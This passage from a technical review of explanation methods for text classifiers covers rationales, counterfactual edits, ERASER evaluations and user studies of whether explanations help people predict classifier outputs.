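A rationale's agreement with human annotations is still worth measuring when the reader wants to check the label. One ERASER dataset contains clinical trial reports averaging 4,761 tokens. The classifier must determine whether a treatment changed a particular outcome, and doctors marked the relevant passages. Someone checking the answer needs the right passage, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

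Comparing rationales with human marks can also reveal a failure that accuracy doesn't show, as in Hu and Yu's test with a planted code. On a reading-comprehension task in ERASER, the 2016 design reached a label F1 of 0.648 without training on human marks, but its rationales had no overlap with them. Training the selector on the marks raised the overlap to 0.456 but the label F1 only to 0.655.

### Whether explanations help people predict a classifier

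A more practical test is whether people can use an explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal had 32 students predict the outputs of neural networks, one of which classified sentences from film reviews. In one test, the students saw 16 examples with the model's labels and predicted its output on new sentences. They then saw explanations of the same 16 examples and predicted again. In a separate test, they predicted the model's output on altered versions of sentences whose explanations they had seen.

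The explanations included a close relative of each kind discussed here. Anchor, like a rationale, lists words that almost always preserve the prediction when other words change. The "decision boundary" method shows an edited sentence that changes the prediction with the fewest replacements found, along with the steps leading to it. Before seeing explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on text. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

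| Explanation | Change on text | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: five words with weights | +1.0 | ±9.6 |
| Anchor: words that preserve the prediction | +1.7 | ±9.4 |
| Decision boundary: an edit that changes it | −1.9 | ±13.3 |
| Several methods combined | +3.8 | ±11.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Only a few students tested each method, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain from word sets or edits, and it can't show which is better. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

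In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 participants to work with classifiers that distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label, then had up to three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident, without changing the experience described. They saw the classifier's response to each edit. Some groups also saw highlights on 20 training reviews, but the ten test reviews had no highlights.

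These are the test results for a BERT classifier, except that the share of correct guesses covers both phases:

| Help during training | Correct guesses | Predictions flipped | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
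| The same highlights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The cue words were the 20 strongest for each label in a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT. Seeing these words clearly helped people change the predictions, but no explanation clearly improved their guesses about the label. People can make an edit if they know a few words that push the classifier one way, but to guess the label they also need to know how all the words in a review combine.

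Nearly half of the substitutions in the LIME group replaced words in the top 20% of those highlighted, so the LIME result is not due to people ignoring the highlights. The cue words may have been more useful on new reviews because they apply to many reviews, while a highlight applies to only one. The study tested how well highlights help people write counterfactual edits, but not whether seeing finished edits would help more.

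A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people used rationales and counterfactual edits to predict the same text classifier. Recent studies address related questions:

- *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) had people review a classifier of textbook excerpts that displayed its top five words. They saw three rounds of 15 texts, and the study examined how giving feedback affected their trust and their impression of its accuracy.
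- *iFlip* (2026) had people rate edited news sentences for completeness, understandability and cohesiveness. Hase and Bansal's results are a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence that the edits help people predict a classifier.
- *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that written reasoning helped simulators predict a model much more than descriptions of important words did. It also warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanation, so gains in such tests may not carry over to human readers.

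### Which test each system is built to pass

The table compares the main systems. "Keep-only" and "removal" refer to the ERASER tests, and "replacement" means putting other words in the same positions.

| System | What a reader sees | Test it is built to pass | Test it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design, HardKuma and SPECTRA | The words the predictor received | Keep-only, with its own predictor | Removal, if other words repeat the evidence; human marks, if the selector uses a code |
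| 2016 design with complement predictor | As much of the evidence for the label as it can find | Removal | Human marks, if unrelated words go with the label in the data |
| Class-wise rationalization | Words for and against a label | Distinguishing real evidence for a label from imitations | Human marks, if the words concern another aspect |
| Causal rationalization | Words that matter to the predictor while the rest stay hidden | Removal of one word from the rationale | Removal from the full text, if other words repeat the evidence |
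| MaRC and RTP | A highlight for a classifier that reads everything | Keep-only and removal | Replacement, if new words in the unselected positions change the label |
| Exact search for sufficient sets | Words that fix the label | Replacement of all other words | Removal, if other words repeat the evidence |
| MiCE | An edited text | Replacement that flips the classifier | Validity according to a separate judge |
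| CREST | A rationale and an edit of the same words | Replacement that produces a valid edit | Flip rate on a different classifier; closeness, with a large budget |
| Language model explaining itself | A word list, an edit or written reasons | No particular test, unless someone trains it for one | Flip rate in a fresh prompt; closeness |
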